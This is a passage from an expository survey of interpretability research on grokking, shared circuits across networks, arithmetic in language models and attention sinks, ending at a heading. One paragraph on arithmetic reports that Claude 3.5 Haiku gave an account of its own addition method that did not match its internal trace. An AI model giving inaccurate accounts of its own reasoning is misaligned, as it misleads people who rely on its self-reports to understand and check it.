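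The two explanations may be compatible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a network quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. Kumar and colleagues don't predict how much data or time the transition needs.

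### Rounding errors in the softmax

Some networks never grok without regularisation, which lazy training doesn't explain. When Nanda and colleagues turned off weight decay, their network memorised the training pairs but did not generalise. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the general circuit never formed. The network could still grok when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, but not when they used L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights.

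Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this failure to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss just by scaling up all its logits, without changing any predictions. In a network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, making every weight 10 percent larger multiplies the logits by 1.33. If the right answer's logit was 5 above that of the only alternative, the gap grows to 6.66 and the loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.0013.

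Prieto and colleagues found that updates after memorisation point largely in the direction that scales up the logits, with a similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. They argue that this scaling delays generalisation and can eventually stop learning through what they call softmax collapse. If the right answer's logit leads by 17, softmax adds 1 and e^−17, which is about 0.00000004, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, so training on the example no longer raises the logit of its right answer.

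They tested this by computing the softmax in 64-bit precision, which delayed collapse and allowed test accuracy to rise further. They also tried StableMax, a version of softmax that replaces the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks with StableMax grokked without regularisation, even though their weights grew substantially.

To test the explanation for the delay, the team removed the part of each update that points along the current weights. One transformer trained this way reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, without overfitting first. The delay also disappeared when the team made the pairs harder to memorise by representing each number as a random code of 14 binary digits instead of giving it its own separate input. Modular addition therefore leads to grokking only when the numbers are represented in a way that makes the pairs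 easy to memorise.

The finding of Nanda and colleagues holds for their setup, but it doesn't show that grokking needs regularisation in general:

| Experiment | Network and loss | Result without weight decay or other regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer, cross-entropy with softmax | Memorises but doesn't grok |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two-layer network, squared error | Groks while its weights grow |
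| Prieto and colleagues | Three-layer network, cross-entropy with StableMax | Groks while its weights grow |
| Prieto and colleagues | Deeper network, squared error | Doesn't generalise |

Cross-entropy is the usual logarithmic loss. Squared error limits the scaling because logits that grow too large overshoot their targets. This explains why Kumar's network could grok without weight decay. The last row shows that avoiding the scaling problem is not always enough.

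Prieto and colleagues also varied Kumar's α in deeper networks and in networks trained with cross-entropy, again without regularisation. Varying α changed when these networks memorised, but no value made them grok. Laziness therefore seems to control the length of the delay in networks that can generalise, but not whether a network can generalise.

Experiments that only vary weight decay can't distinguish between these explanations, because weight decay has a role in each: it favours efficient circuits, may push a network out of lazy training, and stops the logits from growing without limit. The explanations also partly address different questions. Varma and colleagues explain which solution the network ends up with if training continues long enough, Kumar and colleagues explain why good features develop late, and Prieto and colleagues explain why training can stall before they do. None of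 them fully explains why the jump is so sudden.

### Low rank accompanies the jump

Another proposal is that networks grok because training compresses their weight matrices. A weight matrix combines many directions of different strengths, and its effective rank measures how many of them matter. A matrix with four equally strong directions has an effective rank of 4, but if one direction is seven times as strong as each of the others, the effective rank is about 2.6. Several studies have found that effective rank falls as test accuracy rises, but the fall could be either a cause or a consequence of grokking.

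Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 one-layer transformers to add modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. Those 29 all memorised the training data within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking, which they define as 95 percent test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. This wide range makes it possible to tell whether the timing of compression tracks memorisation or grokking.

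The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the MLP layer fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset of grokking, whether the onset was early or late, and the two times had a correlation of 0.99. Mehendale and Chopra ignored the first 4,000 steps, because weight decay alone shrinks the random starting weights to 2 percent of their size by then, which lowers the rank in every network. After that, the rank fell by about 60 percent in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23 percent in seven that memorised without grokking.

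However, the fall starts about 1,900 steps before the onset on average. In 28 of the 29 networks, test accuracy had already reached 10 percent by the time the fall started, so compression is part of the transition but doesn't seem to start it.

#### Forcing a low rank

Timing can't establish causes, so Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank from the start of training. They wrote a matrix as the product of two narrower ones, which restricts how many directions it can use. Splitting a matrix in two changes training even without a limit, so their control was a split matrix with full rank. The finished networks need only about 13 directions in the MLP input matrix and 8 in the embedding matrix, so most of these limits leave enough room for the solution:

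| Matrix | Rank limit | Runs that grokked | Average onset in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split matrix | None | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| MLP input | None (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| MLP input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | None (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
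| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

Imposing compression in advance did not clearly help grokking, which is evidence against compression being its cause. Limits on the MLP input matrix left the onset unchanged or made grokking later and less reliable, and limits on the embedding matrix prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. A few of the average onset times are lower than the control's, but they leave out the runs that never grokked. With five runs per setting, the details are also noisy. For example, a limit of 32 on the embedding matrix was worse than the stricter limit of 24.

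Results from a simpler network without attention show why the control matters. Splitting the network's first matrix without limiting its rank moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. When the matrix was split and its rank was limited to 32, the onset came at about step 4,100. The limit therefore made grokking more than twice as slow as in the split control, though it would seem to make grokking three times as fast if compared only with the original network.

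Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. Their evidence is good for modular arithmetic, the only kind of task they studied. The experiments don't rule out that compression helps to complete the transition, because a limit that applies from the first step might interfere with the search for a solution in a way that later compression does not. They are also weak evidence against Varma's theory, which is about the size of the weights, since a matrix can have a low rank and large weights at the same time.

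#### What the network compresses

Researchers often measure compression by deleting weak directions until test accuracy drops. Mehendale and Chopra show that this can be misleading. As the right answer's lead over the others grows, the outputs can change more before any prediction changes, so fewer directions seem necessary. In the network without attention, the number needed to preserve accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 of 128 directions, but keeping the outputs within 10 percent of their original values still required at least 122.

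The transformers' matrices also compressed by the stricter measure. About 3,000 steps before the onset, each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10 percent, and by the end of training it needed 8 to 13. Most of this narrowing coincided with the cleanup phase. The final range also fits the Fourier algorithm, since the embeddings used about four frequencies and each frequency takes two directions.

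### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models rarely meet the strict definition of grokking, because they see most of their training text only about once.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a looser version of grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The team used ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low until the end. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge.

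Li and colleagues found delays between memorisation and generalisation within smaller groups of data, which they call local grokking, but no single moment when the model had memorised all its data and then began to generalise. They grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became reliably correct, then paired training and test groups with similar content. In four pairs from mathematics, test accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

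During these delays, the model began to route texts it had already memorised along more similar paths through the experts, and its choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with the test results, so they might help developers track generalisation without running costly tests.

This isn't grokking in the strict sense. The test questions differ from the training task, which is to predict the next token, and low loss on a text doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be low before the model has seen the text, because it has learned from similar ones. They also focused on questions that the model eventually answered reliably and grouped them by when this happened, which makes a jump in each group's accuracy around that time more likely. The study shows that language models can keep improving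 on a subject after the loss on related texts has levelled off, but not that they replace memorised answers with a general circuit.

### Whether grokked circuits transfer

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied a task closer to language but still artificial. A model learns single facts, such as "Ada Lovelace's father was Byron" and "Byron was born in London", and then has to combine them to say where Lovelace's father was born. The training data contained 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The model saw every fact individually, but 2,000 of these facts never appeared in combined questions. The team used transformers that apply the same weights repeatedly, because ordinary transformers struggle to combine facts this way.

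This case fits the strict definition well. The model had learned its training questions by about step 100,000, but its answers to combined questions with the held-out facts stabilised only after a million steps. To see how the model found these answers, the team translated its intermediate activations into words. Over the 200,000 steps after it learned the training questions, the model began to produce the linking entity (here, Byron) in its middle layers. Only later did it learn to use this entity to reach the final answer.

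The model already used the same route for facts that it had seen in combined questions. When the team added enough training questions that used each held-out fact in both positions, the model learned the route for those facts within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking here gradually connected more facts to an existing way of reasoning rather than creating a new one.

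As with induction heads, the behaviour alone doesn't establish the mechanism, because a model can show a grokking curve without this circuit. When the team added only questions with the held-out facts in the second position, accuracy still rose late, but the model did not reach the correct answers through the linking entity.

The team then taught the models 2,000 new facts. Suppose a model already knows where De Morgan was born and learns that he was Lovelace's tutor. Models with the intended circuit could immediately say where her tutor was born. But if they learned that Byron went to school at Harrow, they could not say where Lovelace's father went to school, even though they correctly identified Byron as her father. They needed either another long period of grokking or many more examples with the new facts. Models that had grokked without the intended circuit learned the new facts individually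 but could not combine them with old ones.

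## Do different networks learn the same circuit?

Reverse engineering a single small network takes a lot of work, so researchers want to know whether the result applies to other networks. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits.

Saying that two networks learned the same circuit can mean that they behave the same way, that they also use the same algorithm, or, most strongly, that they also have the same weights apart from the order of their neurons. Reordering neurons along with all their connections does not change the output. Induction heads that match shifted tokens and those that use pointer arithmetic behave the same way but use different algorithms. The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues used the same algorithm with different key frequencies, so their weights differed.

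Modular arithmetic is a good test of universality because many different networks learn it perfectly. Any remaining difference between them must be in how they compute the answer.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. In the two networks they studied most closely, one of each kind, the embeddings placed the numbers on circles.

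The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the clock algorithm, in which attention can help multiply the waves for a and b. Constant attention can only average the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that the network with constant attention used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7 with frequency 1, the two numbers are at (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97), so their average is (−0.56, −0.27). This midpoint lies at an angle of about 206 degrees, half the sum of the two numbers' angles, which is 411 degrees. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle to 411 degrees, or one full turn plus 51 degrees, which is the position of 1, the right answer. For some pairs with the same sum, such as 2 and 6, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle still gives the right answer, because the difference of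 180 degrees becomes a full turn.

The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this distance also scales the logit:

pizza logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock's logit is the second factor alone. The extra factor brings all the logits from a frequency close to zero when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of that frequency's circle, so other frequencies must provide the answer. For example, 60 and 4 differ by 56, and modulo 113 their factor is about 0.014 at frequency 1 but 0.98 at frequency 14.

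Zhong and colleagues compared the two networks in several ways:

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to a's and b's embeddings | 99% | 33% |
| Variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six strongest embedding directions, or three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

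These results fit the two algorithms, because a pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect, while in a clock network the effect of changing a depends on b. When the team kept only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula also explained 99 percent of the variation in the logits from each circle, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

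The MLP layer can double an angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how the neurons do it together. Each neuron's output wave has twice the phase of its input wave, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. With s = w(a + b)/2, the exact area over all phases φ from −π to π is:

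∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Yip and colleagues used this to calculate limits on the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers, and found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

They also found that pizza networks use extra waves at twice each key frequency. Numbers on opposite sides of one circle are close together on a circle with twice the frequency, so these waves help with the pairs that the pizza algorithm handles badly. The extra waves also make the network's logits look more like those of a clock network. Zhong and colleagues had seen such paired circles, but in their network the extra ones contributed little to the final predictions.

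### What decides between them

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention. They multiplied the learned attention weights by a number α between 0 and 1 and added 1 − α to each. Networks with a high α mostly learned the clock algorithm, and those with a low α mostly learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two.

Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks also appeared to use the clock for some frequencies and the pizza for others.

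However, these two algorithms cover only a minority of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12 percent for those with two to four layers. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of them unexplained. A researcher who studied only one of these networks could easily have mistaken its algorithm for the general solution.

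### Representations or cosets

Researchers asked a similar question about other operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, since adding 5 and then 3 is the same as adding 8, and adding 108 undoes adding 5.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b, and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is right, because undoing c then leaves everything where it started.

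For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the diagonal entries of a rotation by θ sum to 2 cos θ. The logit is therefore 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's logit. Each key frequency corresponds to a different representation.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and removing the remaining variation lowered the test loss by 70 percent. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible directions, exactly the number needed for these two representations.

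The networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in a weak form, where networks follow the same principles, but not in a strong form, where they learn the same features and circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion even about the principles. They found that neurons sort the rearrangements into cosets, which here are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to position 5".

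Suppose a neuron checks whether two successive rearrangements move an object from position 1 to position 5. It gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the first rearrangement moves the object from position 1 to position 2, it adds that position's value, 2. If the second moves the object in position 2 to position 5, it subtracts the same value, and the total is zero. If the second instead moves the object in position 3 to position 5, it subtracts 0 and the total is 2. A total of zero therefore means that the two rearrangements together move the object from position 1 to position 5. ReLU turns negative totals into zero as well, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final positions are enough to identify the answer.

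#### Evidence for each account

Both teams' ablations supported their own accounts but could not settle the dispute. Stander and colleagues proved that a neuron that is constant on cosets also tends to use only a few representations, so removing the weights that matter for one proposed mechanism also damages the other.

Other evidence favoured cosets. The representation account does not explain why a neuron would have the same value for every rearrangement in a coset, but the great majority of neurons in 228 networks did. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss, which makes sense if a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from everything else. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1.

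In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but didn't explain how the neurons work together. They found that the weights come from small sets of vectors, and that multiplying a set by any of the representation's matrices only reorders its vectors. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Any neuron weights built from these sets fit both earlier descriptions.

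This also explains why networks learned one representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two should be equally easy to learn. According to Wu and colleagues, a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues tested each account by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, then calculates how far the real network can differ from it. If the account leaves out too much, the guaranteed minimum is 0 percent. The coset account gave 0 percent for all 100 networks tested. The new account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100, in about a third of the time it took to try every input, but it gave 0 percent for roughly half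 of the 100.

A guarantee of 0 percent doesn't prove an account wrong, since the program's bound may have been too conservative. But Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset account could not hold, and the effects went in the same direction as before. Interventions can rule out an explanation, but passing them is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, even in a network this small.

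### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), tries to unite the clock, the pizza and the cosets. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the number is 10.

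These lists are cosets, but they don't exist for a prime modulus such as 113. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so an approximate coset around 50 might contain 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66. Neurons with this frequency respond to the group instead of a single answer. Another frequency gives a different group, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share.

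This also suggests how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus, and each frequency contributes a wave of height 1. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for n = 113, and eight are enough for n = 12,769, which is 113 squared. The required number grows with the logarithm of n, and the trained networks followed the same trend.

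McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers. Replacing the first-layer neurons with simple waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated formulas. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but the shared algorithm is very general. It requires only that a network combine several partial clues about the answer, however it computes them, so the clock and the pizza both qualify. The team also studied only modular addition and relied on Stander's results for rearrangements. It is still a conjecture that the same idea applies to all groups.

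*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the clock as originally described doesn't occur in practice. Moisescu-Pareja's team downloaded one clock and one pizza network from Zhong's team and examined the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, with two directions explaining over 99 percent of the variation. A true clock would produce a circle, because its points would all be the same distance from the centre. The neurons in the clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong's team had considered typical of the pizza.

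Their proof assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, which excludes the clock. Their argument therefore depends on how well real networks fit this assumption. The shared disc is strong evidence that the two networks prepare the numbers for the MLP layer in much the same way. But Zhong and colleagues measured differences in the outputs, so whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how detailed a definition of "algorithm" one uses.

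### Multiplication and the right kind of wave

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that how many frequencies a network appears to use for multiplication modulo a prime depends on the order in which one lists the numbers. Earlier studies found that networks used all frequencies instead of a few, which made multiplication look like an exception.

Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents modulo 112 with the same waves that other networks use for addition.

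Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, and it grokked multiplication between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embeddings, and none of the 512 neurons had a clear frequency. With the numbers ordered by exponent, there were four key frequencies, and 496 neurons each responded mostly to a single one. The same pattern appeared for ten primes, and in about 80 percent of the networks trained modulo 113 with different random seeds. Nguyen doesn't report ablations, so the evidence that the network uses these frequencies is less complete than for addition.

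The trick with exponents fails when the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be undone. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied a transformer that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165.

Each class is itself a group. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form one class. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, just as multiplying by 1 normally does, and every multiplication within the class can be undone. Chen and colleagues found that a few frequencies accounted for over 94 percent of the wave strength in the embeddings of each class large enough to analyse. They propose that the network first identifies the class of the answer and then uses waves within that class. This extends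 the approach of Chughtai and colleagues to an operation that does not form a group.

The waves also appear in networks that don't predict tokens. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to add modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the numbers. Given pictures of two letters, it had to draw the letter for their sum. When each letter always looked the same, the network grokked the task and combined waves according to the usual addition identities.

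### Addition in language models

A language model also has to find the numbers in a text before it can add them. Exoo, Bietti and Sous studied this step in *Assign and Add* (2026), using a two-layer transformer and tasks such as "b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", again modulo 59. A modified induction head looked up the value of b, and the MLP layer then added the numbers. The same MLP circuit did the addition whether the numbers came from variables or appeared directly. In isolation, this circuit got 99.94 percent of all sums right. The network could also add pairs it had never seen in any form during training.

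Full language models have learned arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around at a prime number. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines a straight line with waves. The line represents a number's size, and the waves repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which suits the decimal system. They argue that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers, much like the clock. Replacing real activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of their effect on the answer, but the study doesn't show exactly how the MLP neurons combine the two helices.

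Nikankin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each recognise a simple pattern. One neuron might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Together, these neurons usually make the right answer the most likely one, though none can solve the problem alone.

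The two accounts may be more similar than they sound. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 10 responds to sums with particular last digits, so it would look like a heuristic if studied alone. Combining a range with a remainder is also close to the approximate remainder algorithm.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such a combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the sum was about 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together, these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the trace.

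*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests that one circuit can serve several kinds of addition. It identifies 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help with plain sums as well as questions about hours, months and weekdays. The model uses ordinary decimal addition to find the month six months after August, although a clock with 12 positions would be the natural method. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then has to convert 14 to February. Neurons with a period of 100 matter only for plain sums, presumably because months and weekdays involve much smaller numbers.

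For one type of question about hours, the interventions had these effects:

| Change to the MLP layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
| Keep only the 28 neurons | 78.8% |
| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 48.4% |
| Reverse the signs of the 28 neurons | 16.7% |

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this is a reason to trust the model on sums it hasn't seen, as long as the circuit still controls the answer. That condition matters because the model still answered almost half of these questions correctly without the 28 neurons, so other parts must also be able to produce the answer.

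## What an attention pattern leaves out

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not why it attends there, what it writes, or whether later layers use that output. Researchers could make sense of the patterns in the modular addition network only after they had worked out its algorithm, and heads in language models present the same difficulty. The 2019 surveys often named heads after their patterns. Circuit analysis instead starts with the pattern and checks it against the rest of the head and the surrounding layers.

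### Attention that moves almost nothing

In many large language models, much of the attention goes to the first token of the text, usually a special marker with no meaning of its own. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens attention sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt. The average weight on the marker was at least 0.8 in 78 percent of that model's heads, compared with 46 percent of heads in the version with 8 billion parameters.

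The content of the text has little effect on whether a head forms an attention sink. Using a looser cut-off of 0.3, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found a sink in 99 percent of the heads of Llama 3 8B on ordinary text and in 91 percent on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were also much shorter than those of other tokens, as with BERT's separator token.

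A head must always attend to something because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe if that was the previous token, and otherwise to the starting marker. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. If the lengths were 0.1 and 5, a weight of 0.9 would contribute a vector of length 0.09 for the marker and 4.5 for the apostrophe, but an attention plot would draw both as equally dark lines.

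Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put some of its attention on ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, its OV circuit would have to erase those tokens' vectors to output zero, and the model would then have nothing to average at the trigger. The model must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token when there is no trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position.

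A model can do the task without a sink if its attention weights don't have to sum to one. Results from trained language models fit this explanation. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models with unnormalised attention weights, at sizes up to a billion parameters. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks disappeared when each head had a gate that could scale down its output.

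#### One pattern from several circuits

An attention sink looks much the same in every model, but the circuit behind it can differ. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model. Every query includes a fixed vector, called a bias, that doesn't depend on the current token. The first MLP layer turns the position embedding of position 1 into a vector with a few extremely large entries, and the key weights turn that vector into a key that matches the bias. Every later token therefore gives position 1 a higher attention score, whatever the text.

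The team changed one part at a time and measured the average attention to position 1 from the second half of each text:

| Change | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position embedding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Skip the MLP layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest entries | 0.367 |
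| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there. But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other architectures lack at least one of these parts and still have sinks. Many have no query bias, for example.

#### Sinks can still matter

A sink may contribute little content and still be important to the model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first position. When they left it out at test time, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" in a prompt changed the vectors at other positions much more when the marker was missing. They argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing information between tokens too much. As evidence, they found stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, and almost none in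 a model trained on texts of 128 tokens. The experiments without the marker are harder to interpret because they also gave the models input unlike their training data.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes little, so the attention pattern alone is not enough to identify one. This matters in practice because some tokens that look like sinks do carry information. According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process both images and text holds global information that affects the output.

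### The same pattern with the opposite effect

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that its models with more than 16 layers contained a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, a finding it leaves unexplained. These "anti-copying" heads attend to the same token an induction head would, but make it less likely to be predicted next.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains a head of this kind in the smallest GPT-2 model. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

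Suppose "love" and "war" are the only candidates and have logits of 5 and 4, so the model gives "love" a probability of 73 percent. If the head subtracts 2.4 from the logit of "love", that probability falls to 20 percent. A copying head with the same attention pattern might add 2.4 instead, which would raise it to 97 percent.

McDougall and colleagues checked both of the head's circuits. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token put it among the ten that the head suppressed most. For 96 percent, a query containing the prediction of a token matched that token best. When the team removed everything the head does except this mechanism, the head kept 76.9 percent of its effect on predictions in ordinary web text. This is a thorough account of a head in a real language model, but it doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a word.

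The mechanism also suggests why such a head passes the prefix-matching test. In the sequence A B ... A, induction heads in earlier layers have already made B likely by the time the copy-suppression head acts. The copy-suppression head can then attend to B because the model is about to predict B, without comparing the two A's. In the smallest GPT-2, the head that McDougall and colleagues studied ranked first for both copy suppression and this reversed form of induction. Anthropic's anti-copying heads probably work the same way, but this is unproven because McDougall and colleagues didn't have a comparable circuit analysis for larger models.

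Selecting heads by prefix matching alone could therefore mix heads that copy with heads that prevent copying. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads this way for their ablations, so their groups may have included a few heads that prevent copying.

Copy suppression also complicates ablation. If researchers remove a copying head, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which makes up for part of the damage. McDougall and colleagues measured this in sentences where GPT-2 has to supply one of two names. After they removed the three main heads that copy the name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads.

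### Heads that do more than the test shows

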